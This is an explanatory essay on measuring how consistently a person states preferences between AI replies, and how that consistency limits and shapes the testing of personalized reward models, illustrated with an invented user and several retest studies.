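Many studies skip the conversion and divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building models of more than 2,000 individual people, the average retest accuracy was 81.72% over 17 tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's baseline models reached 71.7%, about 87.7% of the human benchmark. This ratio is a fair way to compare models, but it can exceed 100% even when nothing is wrong with the test. For example, a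 model that predicted 85% of Ana's choices would score 104% of her retest agreement.

Her slips also make a model look worse than it is. If a model picks her usual choice on a share t of the pairs, and she departs from that choice with the same probability e on every pair, its measured accuracy is e + t(1 − 2e). With e at 10%, a measured 74% means that the model picks her usual choice on 80% of pairs. This correction assumes that she is equally likely to slip on every pair, so it should accompany the raw score, not replace it.

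### A retest on replies built from personal memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge replies about their own lives and used a retest to interpret a reward model. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent queries. They could edit these, and they added events from the past month. For each query, one of three commercial models wrote one reply with nine retrieved memories about the participant and another with none. An AI kept the 15 pairs per person in which memory made the most substantial difference. Participants said which reply they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

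After exclusions, 821 judgments from 87 people remained. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was instructed to use them wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Using memories about a user didn't reliably produce a reply that the user liked better.

Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same stored pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the inequality above to the agreement between their earlier and later choices.

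| First judgment | Same reply preferred again | Retest agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| Strong preference | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

These ceilings are approximate because the scale allowed ties. If someone moved from a preference to "about the same", it counted as disagreement. With a forced choice, some of those people would have picked the same reply again, so agreement would probably have been a little higher.

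Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly. Always choosing the reply without memories would have scored 55.0%, and an AI judge that had the participant's memories scored 58.1%. The paper describes the model as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%, but that is only the lowest score a perfect model could get. If every strong preference were equally unstable, a perfect model would score about 85%, which is 12 points higher than the reward model.

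The retest is too small to support either reading with confidence. A 95% interval for 34 out of 46 runs from about 60% to 84%, and this is too narrow because the 46 judgments come from only ten people and are not independent. Memory may also have raised the agreement, since people might still remember a pair of replies about their own lives after three days.

The model also weighs its features in the same way for everybody. There are 12 of them, including the difference in headings, relative length and how relevant the memories are to the query. The researchers fitted the model to some participants and tested it on others, so it had no judgments from the people whose choices it predicted. It therefore can't capture what is peculiar to a person's taste, and a model that also learned from her own judgments might do better.

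The scores also give weak evidence of where the ceiling lies between 74% and 85%. The model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. If every strong preference were equally shaky, no model's expected accuracy could exceed 85% on any subset. The excess is small enough to be luck, since a quarter of the 291 pairs is only about 73, but it is also consistent with some preferences being much firmer than others.

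### Ten sessions of choosing between kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used many more repeats and provides better evidence that people judge some pairs more firmly than others. Participants chose online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three chosen to be controversial and three to be easy. The researchers randomly switched the patients' sides and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats less noticeable. They analysed everyone who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

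In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Participants gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time on the three controversial ones. The paper reports instability of around 10–18% on controversial cases across both studies. Individual stability on a controversial pair ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

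This measure of stability is closer to the accuracy ceiling for that pair than to retest agreement. Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time will match herself on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). The measure slightly overestimates the ceiling. Even a person who tossed a coin would appear about 59% stable over 20 repeats, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance.

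Boerstler and colleagues looked for the cause of the instability. Haste doesn't seem to explain it, because on all three controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. The amount of information wasn't the cause either, because people were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed in all five features, just like the controversial ones.

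Participants tended to be less stable when the choice was close for them. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's own choices, which gave every patient a priority score for that participant. On controversial pairs, the further apart the two scores were, the more stable the participant was (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The method may produce part of this correlation, because the repeated pairs were among the data used to estimate the scores, and inconsistent choices on a pair bring its two scores closer together. But the result is consistent with the longer response times and with the gap between slight and strong preferences in the memory study.

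Whether a pair is a close call depends on the person judging it as well as on the pair. On one controversial pair, the group split 53% to 47%, but individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled views. A tester therefore can't find Ana's close calls by looking for pairs that divide other users.

The researchers also asked how much this wavering affects a model of the person. They fitted a separate model to each session of each participant and had each model choose between the patients in every possible pair (5.76 million pairs in the second study). They counted how often two models of the same participant chose the same patient, and did the same for models of different people and for models fitted to a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule. In the second study, this rule gave the kidney to whoever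 had waited longer and broke ties using the other features in a set order. The table shows average agreement for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sets of answers from one fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models of the fixed rule disagreed on more than 11% of pairs, even though the rule always gives the same answers, because one session has too few answers to recover the rule exactly. In the second study, models of a real person disagreed on about 20% of pairs. Perhaps about 11 of those 20 percentage points come from sparse data, and the other nine from people answering differently in different sessions. This split is rough because people's ways of deciding may be harder to learn than a simple ordered rule.

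Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others, but the comparison used unequal amounts of data. The models compared between people were each fitted to all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models compared within a person were each fitted to one session. Models fitted to less data are noisier and agree less, so using equal amounts of data would probably show a wider gap.

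Ana's developer might want to fit two personal models to separate halves of her 200 fitting pairs and see whether they agree. The developer can then copy the fixed-rule comparison by inventing a rule, applying it without exception to the same pairs, and fitting two models to its answers in the same way. Disagreement between Ana's models would suggest that she is inconsistent only if it exceeds the disagreement between the rule's models.

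### What majority answers buy and cost

If Ana's single answers are unreliable, a tester can ask about each held-out pair three times and use the majority answer. The majority differs from her usual choice only if at least two of the three answers do, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, where e is the chance that a single answer differs. If e is 10% on every pair, this probability is 2.8%, and the ceiling rises from 90% to about 97%. But if she always gives the same answer on most pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the majority answer on the rest is also random, and her ceiling stays at 82%.

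Getting three answers for each of 60 held-out pairs takes 120 more judgments than getting one. The tester can avoid many of these by asking a third time only when the first two answers differ, because otherwise the third can't change the majority. At Ana's 82% agreement rate, the first two answers would differ on about 11 of the 60 pairs, so the tester would need about 71 extra judgments.

Even then, new pairs are usually a better use of her time. Suppose a model correctly predicts her usual choice on 80% of pairs, and she slips 10% of the time. If she spends 131 judgments on getting majority answers for 60 pairs, the estimate of that 80% has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 5.6 points. If she instead judges 131 different pairs once each, and the tester corrects for her slips, the standard error falls to about 4.8 points. Repeats make more sense when suitable pairs are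 scarce, or when a pair is so important that the tester needs to know her settled view of it. They can also help in fitting a model. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line, and a single answer is least dependable on those cases.

Asking Ana about each pair three times doesn't help to locate her ceiling between 82% and 90%. All three answers will match on 73% of pairs whether she slips equally often on every pair or is firm on 64% of them and undecided on the rest. Distinguishing these cases takes four answers per pair. Among 50 pairs, two or three should split two against two in the first case, and about seven in the second. Going from two answers to four on her 50 repeated pairs would take another 100 judgments and, at two weeks a round, another month, in which she might really change her mind.

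## Deciding what a changed answer means

Suppose Ana, the invented user, chose a short reply about a late invoice, then chose the longer one when she was shown the same pair again. Or suppose the personal model favours the short reply and she picks the long one. She may have slipped, by misreading a reply or clicking on the wrong side, or she may have changed her mind. The way the tester asked the question may have influenced her choice. In the second case, the model may also be wrong about her. The tester can't tell which explanation is right from a single answer, but often can from a series of answers.

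| Explanation | How she answers when she sees the pair again | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She goes back to her usual choice, whatever the order or wording | Leave the model alone and count the slip towards her error rate |
| Change of mind | She keeps giving the new answer | Refit on recent judgments, but score old predictions against her old answers |
| Effect of the question | Her choice varies with the side, the wording or the pairs she saw just before | Fix the question and treat the pair as a close call |
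| Model error | She gives the same answer every time, and the model favours the other reply | Count it against the model |

### Showing the pair again

A workable procedure for Ana would be:

1. Take every held-out pair on which she and the model disagree, and about as many at random from those on which they agree.
2. Two weeks later, show her these pairs mixed with new ones, without her earlier choice or the model's prediction.
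3. Show half of them exactly as before. In the other half change one thing, such as the sides or the wording of the question ("Which would you rather have received?" instead of "Which do you prefer?").
4. After another two weeks, show them all once more.
5. Only then ask her for reasons.

Asking Ana again only about the pairs where she and the model disagreed inflates the model's score, because any answer she changes becomes a match. A model that picks her usual choice on 80% of pairs scores 74% if she slips one time in ten. The other 26% consists of 18 points of model error and 8 points of slips. If the developer shows her only those pairs again and replaces her old answers with the new ones, the score rises to 83%, even though the model picks her usual choice on only 80% of pairs. In any case, the main score should use her first answers, because the written claim is about them.

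On the same assumptions, a disagreement between Ana and the model is a model error 69% of the time. If Ana gives the same answer on a single blind repeat, the probability of a model error rises to 95%. If she switches to the model's choice, it falls to 20%. The kidney study found that people waver most on close calls, so a repeat is less informative there.

Wording effects are harder to see in one pair because any single switch could be a slip, so the developer has to compare totals. If Ana repeated 22 of 25 choices on unchanged pairs and 18 of 25 on altered ones, the rewording might have changed some of her answers, though a gap of that size could still be chance.

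Without the unchanged half, there is no way to tell a wording effect from ordinary inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to boost its output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so some of that 16.7% may have nothing to do with wording.

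### Why reasons come last

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people can account for their choices between AI replies. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs. After half of the choices, they saw one reply on a new page, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the reply they had rejected. Participants didn't object to 182 of these 200 swaps (91%, 95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that explained Lucifer's link with Venus. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

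Language models sorted the explanations, with manual checks, and found that 42 drew on the swapped reply, 69 drew on the reply the person had chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace. The 91% figure is therefore not the share of explanations that embraced the wrong reply. Participants were also reading strangers' conversations, and they saw only one reply on the screen when they explained their choice. Ana would probably notice more swaps among letters she had asked for.

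The swap came after the participant had chosen, so the experiment doesn't measure how stable the choices were. It does show that a fluent reason is weak evidence that someone made a choice, let alone that she would make it again. Giving reasons may also change later answers. Wu cites earlier work in which people's swapped choices between faces carried over into what they chose next. If Ana had to defend her first answer, she might repeat it to be consistent. After the last repeat, asking for her reasons can no longer change her answers, and it may reveal something useful, such as a date she misread or a new manager who dislikes long letters.

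Unsound judgments may lower a reward model's accuracy only slightly. Wu also tested this, by flipping some of the labels in a set of 160,800 training pairs, fitting two reward models of different sizes, and testing them on pairs with untouched labels. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and with 30% flipped it lost 4.5. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

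If people prefer reply A to reply B 80% of the time, flipping a tenth of the labels reduces this to 74%. A model that learns from enough such labels still ranks the two correctly, with a smaller gap between them. Occasional slips are therefore less of a concern, but good accuracy is also no evidence that the labels were sound.

Random flips probably understate the effect of real slips, which tend to happen on close calls. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, little of the signal remained in either model. Ana's developer also has only 200 pairs for fitting, so her slips are much less likely to cancel out.

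### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Some answers change because the person had no settled preference. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no opinion. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison and then rate B higher.

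Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in the PRISM data. They found 683 cases in which a participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. The researchers sorted these 44 by their likely cause:

- They called 25 non-attitudes. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
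- They called 14 constructed preferences. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who could have seen it as balanced or as evasive.
- They put four down to faults in the measurement, such as careless reading.
- They judged one to be a real but unsettled view.

These cases can't show how often ratings are inconsistent, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ones. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, not 57% of all PRISM ratings. The sorting is also partly circular, because the paper defines a non-attitude by content that gives no plausible basis for a preference, then reports that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude. A greeting's score might also depend on which other models' replies appeared beside it.

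The distinction is still useful for Ana's close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. A good personal model would put the chance of A near 75% on such a pair, and the developer shouldn't treat the other 25% as mistakes. But if her choice depends on which reply is on the left, it offers nothing worth learning.

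A person can give the same answer on every retest and still have misunderstood the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if the tester meant something else by the word.

### Why it takes three occasions to separate noise from change

Suppose Ana scores 50 stored replies on her rubric, scores them again two weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.72. In the standard model, each score is the sum of a true score, meaning her actual view of the reply at the time, and a random error. The correlation is then a product:

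$$r_{12} = R \times s_{12}$$

Here R is the reliability of the scores, and s₁₂ is the stability, the correlation between her true scores on the two occasions. A value of 0.72 could mean either that her views did not change and her scores have a reliability of 0.72, or that her scores are perfectly reliable and her views changed. As Valera explains in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, this is one equation with two unknowns. More replies would only give a more precise estimate of the product of R and s₁₂.

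The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third occasion solves the problem. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the occasions are, whereas real changes accumulate. The three correlations are therefore

$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

and solving them gives

$$R = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{12}}{R}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{23}}{R}$$

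If Ana's answers correlate at 0.72 between each pair of neighbouring occasions and at 0.648 between the first and third, her reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648, or 0.80, and her stability is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90 per interval. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is noise, but her views have also drifted a little. We would attribute the whole shortfall to noise if the first and third occasions had also correlated at 0.72, and almost all of it to change if they had correlated at 0.52.

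In an example from Valera, 74 adults took a knowledge test before a three-day training course in family planning, straight after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59. Heise's method put the test's reliability at 0.98 and the stability over the course at 0.60, so the correlation was low because the training had changed what people knew, not because the test was poor.

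The method assumes, among other things, that errors on one occasion are unrelated to errors on another, and memory can violate this. If Ana half-remembers her previous scores and this raises the correlation between each pair of neighbouring occasions to 0.77, the formula gives a reliability of 0.91 and a stability of 0.84, and so overstates the change.

The formula also assumes that reliability stays the same on every occasion. If it doesn't, the formula gives the reliability on the middle occasion, as Hout and Hastings point out in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (2012). An alternative that David and James Wiley proposed in 1970 assumes constant error variance instead and estimates a separate reliability for each occasion.

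Finally, the formula assumes that Ana's first view affects her third only through her second. Hout and Hastings suspect that this assumption failed for employment in their data, which came from a national survey that interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. People who lost their jobs in the recession probably had a better chance of working again by 2010 if they had been working in 2006. Ana would violate the assumption if she wanted very short replies during one hectic fortnight and then returned to her earlier preference. The formula would wrongly count some of that temporary change as noise.

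Fifty replies also give imprecise estimates. The standard errors of Ana's reliability and stability are both about 0.10, so her data are compatible with no real change. Estimates can even exceed the theoretical maximum of 1. Hout and Hastings estimated reliabilities closer to 1.1 than to 1.0 for five survey items, and 10.0 for another.

The same formulas work for forced choices with randomised sides if the developer replaces each correlation with 2A − 1, where A is the share of matching choices. Ana's retest agreement of 82% becomes 0.64. The upper limit of 90% for her accuracy ceiling assumed that none of her answers changed because she had changed her mind. If the stability of her choices over those two weeks was 0.90, their reliability would be 0.71, and the upper limit for a test on any one day would be 92%.

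Asking on three occasions separates lasting change from other changes in answers, but it doesn't show what caused those other changes. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* acknowledges that its three-wave method can't distinguish people who guess from people swayed by short-term messages, or either from other measurement errors. To tell these causes apart, Ana's developer needs the altered pairs in the procedure above.

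### Longer series

Heise's formulas don't detect a uniform shift in scores. If Ana became one point stricter about every reply, all three correlations would stay the same. Comparing her average scores would reveal the shift, but averages also fluctuate, so over many weeks a developer needs a way to tell real changes from noise.

Hunter (2026), in *Extending reliability to intensive longitudinal data with the Kalman filter*, proposes a reliability coefficient for this situation. He calls it kappa, after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, and it has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between raters. With one score per week and the constants left out, the model is

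$$f_t = A f_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad y_t = f_t + e_t$$

where f_t is how well the assistant really suits Ana in week t, and y_t is the score she reports. A is the share of last week's level that carries over, q_t is whatever is new this week, with variance Q, and e_t is rating error, with variance E. When A is between −1 and 1, the variance of f settles at Q/(1 − A²), and kappa is the true share of the total variance:

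$$\kappa = \frac{Q/(1-A^2)}{Q/(1-A^2) + E}$$

If Q and E are both 1, kappa is 0.50 when nothing carries over and 0.74 when 80% carries over. A method that treated the weeks as independent would give 0.50 in both cases, because it leaves out the variation that builds up from week to week. Hunter proves that in a model with one underlying factor, kappa is never lower than the corresponding standard coefficient.

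The Kalman filter tracks f_t by forecasting this week's level from last week's, then moving the forecast part of the way towards the new score. It moves the forecast less when scores are noisy. One bad week therefore has a limited effect on the estimate, but a run of bad weeks lowers it.

The approach needs a long series, and Ana's ten weeks would be too few to estimate A, Q and E with any confidence. The model also assumes normally distributed scores, so it suits rubric averages better than choices between two replies. For a process whose variance never stabilizes, Hunter offers a version of kappa that can differ at every time point, but he asks researchers to justify using it. His paper is mathematical and doesn't apply the coefficient to real data.

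### Can a model be truer to Ana than her own answer?

If some of Ana's answers are slips, a model that has learned her general pattern might represent her better than her own answers on a bad day. A well-known result in psychology seems to support this.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted those ratings from the 11 test scales. He then checked each psychologist's ratings and the matching formula's predictions against the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of these comparisons. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest,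 they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

The formula is more accurate than the psychologist because it applies the psychologist's own policy consistently. On average, the formulas' predictions correlated at 0.31 with the diagnoses. The psychologists followed their formulas imperfectly (a correlation of 0.77), which reduced the accuracy they got from the policy to about 0.24. Skill that a linear formula can't express added about 0.05, so their overall correlation was 0.28, slightly below the formulas'.

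Goldberg needed the diagnoses to show that the formulas were better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* likewise compares how well models and human intuition predict a numerical outcome, such as a student's grades. If Ana and the model disagree about a letter, there is no such outside criterion for deciding which of them was right about what she prefers.

The nearest substitute is her own usual choice. If she departs from it one time in ten, her answers match it 90% of the time. To match it more often than her answers do, a model would have to pick her usual choice on more than 90% of pairs. Its measured accuracy would then exceed 82%, which is her retest agreement. So when slips are equally likely on every pair, the model has to predict her answers better than her own earlier answers do. Few models seem to do this. The baseline models for Twin-2K-500 and the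 reward model for replies with personal memories both fell short of their participants' retest agreement.

Even if the model passed, its predictions would be a poor basis for overruling her. Her usual choice might reflect a lasting weakness for flattery, which the model would reproduce more consistently than she does. And if she had really changed her mind, the model would keep predicting her old choices. When she contradicts a confident prediction, that is a good reason only to show her the pair again.

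### Which of her answers counts

There is a good case for treating Ana's latest answer as final. She has to live with the assistant, and a developer who is allowed to dismiss her answers as mistakes can explain away any failure. She also shouldn't have to prove she is consistent before anyone takes her "no" seriously.

But Ana may have given her latest answer when she was tired, or chosen a reply because it was longer. Wu recommends protocols that make people set out their criteria before they choose, and Ana might well prefer that a developer hold her to what she decided when she had time to read. However, asking her to reflect is also a way of eliciting an answer, and whoever decides how long she waits and which facts she looks up has some influence over the result. If people often form preferences in the course of being asked, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, then her slow answers are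 constructed too, though on a better basis.

In everyday use, the latest instruction should take precedence, because a person who asks for a shorter letter wants one now. In validation, the developer should use the kind of judgment named in the written claim. If two answers of that kind conflict, Ana can review both replies and both of her choices once the last repeat is done, and say which choice stands or that she has no preference. The developer can report these decisions beside the score from her first answers.

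### When to retest a target in use

A correct target may become wrong within months, and stability gives a rough idea of how soon. If Ana's true scores have a stability of 0.90 over two weeks, and the drift continues at that rate, their correlation with the original scores will be 0.73 after six weeks and 0.53 after twelve. Tastes may settle down instead, so these figures are only a reason to check after a month or two. Her written statements will probably last longer, since 92% of returning PRISM participants still agreed with theirs after two years.

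The model's own errors can also give a warning. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, built a system that chooses between language models' replies for each user and keeps a running average of its prediction errors:

$$\text{new average} = 0.3 \times \text{old average} + 0.7 \times \text{latest error}$$

When a user's ratings become surprising, the system tries a wider range of replies. In a test on PRISM data, models that received no updates after a shift in preferences scored 0.480, below the 0.537 from picking replies at random. The researchers imposed these shifts, so the test shows how harmful an outdated model can be but doesn't measure how often people's preferences change.

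This average reacts almost at once. If it stood at 0.10 and one prediction missed by 0.60, it would jump to 0.45. That suits a system that responds only by experimenting a little more, but a retest takes the person's time, so one miss shouldn't trigger it. A slower rule would be to collect 20 new judgments a month and retest if the model predicts 11 or fewer correctly. A model that normally predicts 75% of someone's choices would do that badly by chance only about 4% of the time. However, if accuracy had fallen to 60%, the rule would trigger a retest in only about 40% of months. Some events should prompt a retest regardless of the score, such as a new job, a new kind of request, or a replacement of the language model that writes the replies.

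The retest should include old pairs as well as new ones. If Ana still repeats about 82% of her old choices, her preferences have probably not changed much, and the new requests are unlike those the model learned from, so the developer needs her judgments on them. If she now reverses many of her old choices, and does so again two weeks later, she has changed her mind. Even then the change may be partial, as Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy stress. Someone who starts to want longer answers hasn't stopped caring whether they are accurate. The developer should find out which kinds of pairs she now answers differently and keep the old judgments on the rest.

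## Choosing the test cases

A test score applies only to the kind of cases in the test. If Ana, the invented user, mostly wants help with letters, she can learn little from a score on general-knowledge questions about how well the assistant will help her. The choice of cases also affects how hard the test is, so the same model can look excellent or barely better than chance on the same person's judgments.

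### Sampling her own requests

The best source is a log of what Ana has asked. Her developer could choose the 60 held-out pairs like this:

1. List her requests from the weeks the test covers, leaving out any that went into fitting.
2. Merge repeated attempts at the same request into one.
3. Draw at random from letters and from advice, in the proportions in which she asks for them. If 70% of her requests concern letters, 42 of the 60 pairs should too.
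4. Have the assistant she will use write two replies to each request at its normal settings, and keep the pair even if the replies are much alike.

A log has gaps. If Ana withholds private requests, the developer should record how many she withheld and what kind they were. She may also have stopped asking for things the assistant did badly, so it is worth asking her what she would like to use the assistant for and adding a few of those requests.

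Prompts from a public benchmark are convenient, but in a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of the mostly technical respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what they would expect from its benchmark scores.

### Pairs selected for large differences

Answers are noisy when the two replies in a pair are almost equally good, but dropping these pairs raises the score without improving the model. Suppose 40% of Ana's ordinary pairs are clear and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 60% are close calls and it gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy on her ordinary use is 72%. If the developer drops half of the close calls, the measured accuracy rises to 77%, and if the developer drops them all, it rises to 90%.

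In its *Llama 2* report (2023), Meta found that reward models were most accurate when annotators had called one reply "significantly better", and less accurate as the replies became more alike. This is because a moderate error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order of two replies whose scores are far apart (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026).

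Benchmarks for personal models often filter their pairs heavily. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built one from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models. It removed PRISM pairs that the user had rated less than 10% apart, which makes the test easier. It also used an AI to screen out requests with little room for personalisation, and kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, which makes the test harder. On the remaining PRISM pairs, a large language model with no information about the user scored 54%, which is unsurprising because the pairs were selected for disagreement among such judges. *P-GenRM* (2026) used the same benchmark, so its results are comparable with earlier ones, but none of these scores estimates how often a model would be right in ordinary use.

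Other researchers deliberately generate replies that differ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) selected controversial prompts and generated pairs of replies with contrasting characteristics. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a language model write one reply that followed a user's personal rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters gave the two kinds of reply average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the rubric. Ana will rarely see two replies that differ this much. The replies that avoided the rubric also scored lower for helpfulness (4.30 against 4.97 on questions about society and culture), although the paper says that its pairs differ only in personal fit. The difference in helpfulness may partly explain why the best model reached 76% in one subject area without any information about the user.

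Such pairs are a reasonable test of whether a model has learned anything about a person, but they can't support a claim about the replies she will receive.

### Reserving places for rare cases

A random sample represents Ana's usual requests well but her rare ones badly. Suppose 2% of her requests have serious consequences, such as a resignation letter, an answer to a formal complaint, or advice on whether to sign a contract. A random sample of 60 requests has a 30% chance of including none of these.

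In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested one way of finding such cases, using the borrowed idea of a "critical state", a situation in which the best action is worth much more than the average of the available actions. For Ana, a request is critical if a typical reply would be much worse for her than the best one. An angry customer's email might qualify, but a thank-you note would not. In their experiments, selecting critical states produced long tests with many redundant questions, because many situations were critical for the same reason. Ana's list should therefore test for different kinds of mistakes, since ten letters that all test whether the assistant notices a deadline are little better than one.

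Ana should name these cases before she sees any of the model's predictions. The developer can add, say, 12 such pairs to the 60 ordinary ones and report them separately, because pooling them would misstate the accuracy she usually sees. If the model is right on 48 of the 60 ordinary pairs and six of the 12 critical ones, the pooled accuracy is 75%, but weighting each group by its share of her requests gives 79%. The critical cases are more useful when examined individually. If the model favours a resignation letter that insults her manager, that is a reason not to use it for such letters, whatever its average accuracy.

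### Value Alignment Verification

Brown and colleagues also asked whether a few well-chosen questions could do the work of a large sample. They had in mind a kind of driving test that a person could give to any AI agent to check whether it shares her values. Their method represents values as weights on features. If Φ(A) lists how much of each feature outcome A contains, and w lists the weights, then the value of A is the weighted sum w · Φ(A). A person who prefers A to B must have weights that satisfy

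$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) > 0$$

Geometrically, this inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half and keeps one side. The test then works as follows:

1. Collect the person's preferences and write each one as an inequality.
2. Find the region of weights that satisfies all of them.
3. Discard every question whose answer follows from the others.
4. Ask the agent the remaining questions. If it gives the person's answer every time, its own weights lie in the region.

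Suppose Ana cares about two features of a letter, brevity and candour. She prefers one extra unit of brevity to one extra unit of candour, so brevity has the larger weight. She also prefers two extra units of candour to one of brevity, so the ratio of brevity's weight to candour's is between 1 and 2. A choice between two extra units of brevity and three of candour would narrow that range. If she chooses brevity, the ratio is above 1.5, and if she chooses candour, it is below.

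If Ana chooses brevity, a personal model with a ratio of 1.2 would pass the first two questions and fail the third. A model with a ratio of 1.7 would pass all three, but if Ana's own ratio is 1.9, it would disagree with her about trade-offs between 1.7 and 1.9. Passing therefore shows that a model is close to her only to the extent that the region of passing ratios is small.

Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test can verify exact alignment, meaning that whatever the agent considers best is also best by the person's standards. The theorem has these conditions:

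- The agent is rational, in the sense that it always picks an action that maximises some reward function.
- The agent's reward function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same features.
- The tester can ask for the agent's weights, its rewards, its estimates of long-term value, or its preferences between courses of action.

The theorem also assumes the person's reward function is known, and it covers only one environment. In a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational agent.

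The rationality condition matters because a tester who can only watch an agent act cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations. An agent that acts at random might happen to act well every time. An assistant that samples its replies at random presents the same problem. A personal model is easier to test because it scores any reply.

However, it may have far too many features. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues used describes each reply by 4,096 numbers. With 200 preferences between pairs of replies, such a model's weights could still change in at least 3,896 independent directions without altering its score difference on any pair. A short test is more plausible with a handful of features, such as ratings on the five items of Ana's rubric. Even then, her preferences may not be a weighted sum of those ratings. For example, she might care about candour only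 when her plan has a flaw.

### How one wrong answer spoils the test

The method treats every answer as certain. Suppose Ana's true ratio is 1.2, but she mistakenly chooses brevity on the third pair. The region now runs from 1.5 to 2, so a model with exactly her weights fails and a model with a ratio of 1.8 passes. Later answers can't correct the mistake. If she later says, correctly, that her ratio is below 1.3, no weights satisfy all her answers and every model fails.

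If Ana slips one time in ten, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six answers is a slip. She probably slips more often on questions that narrow the region, because they are designed to be close calls.

A noise-tolerant version needs an estimate of how often she answers by mistake. Each answer then makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. If ratios above and below 1.5 are equally likely at first, one answer favouring brevity raises the probability of a ratio above 1.5 to 90%, and a second, independent one raises it to 99%.

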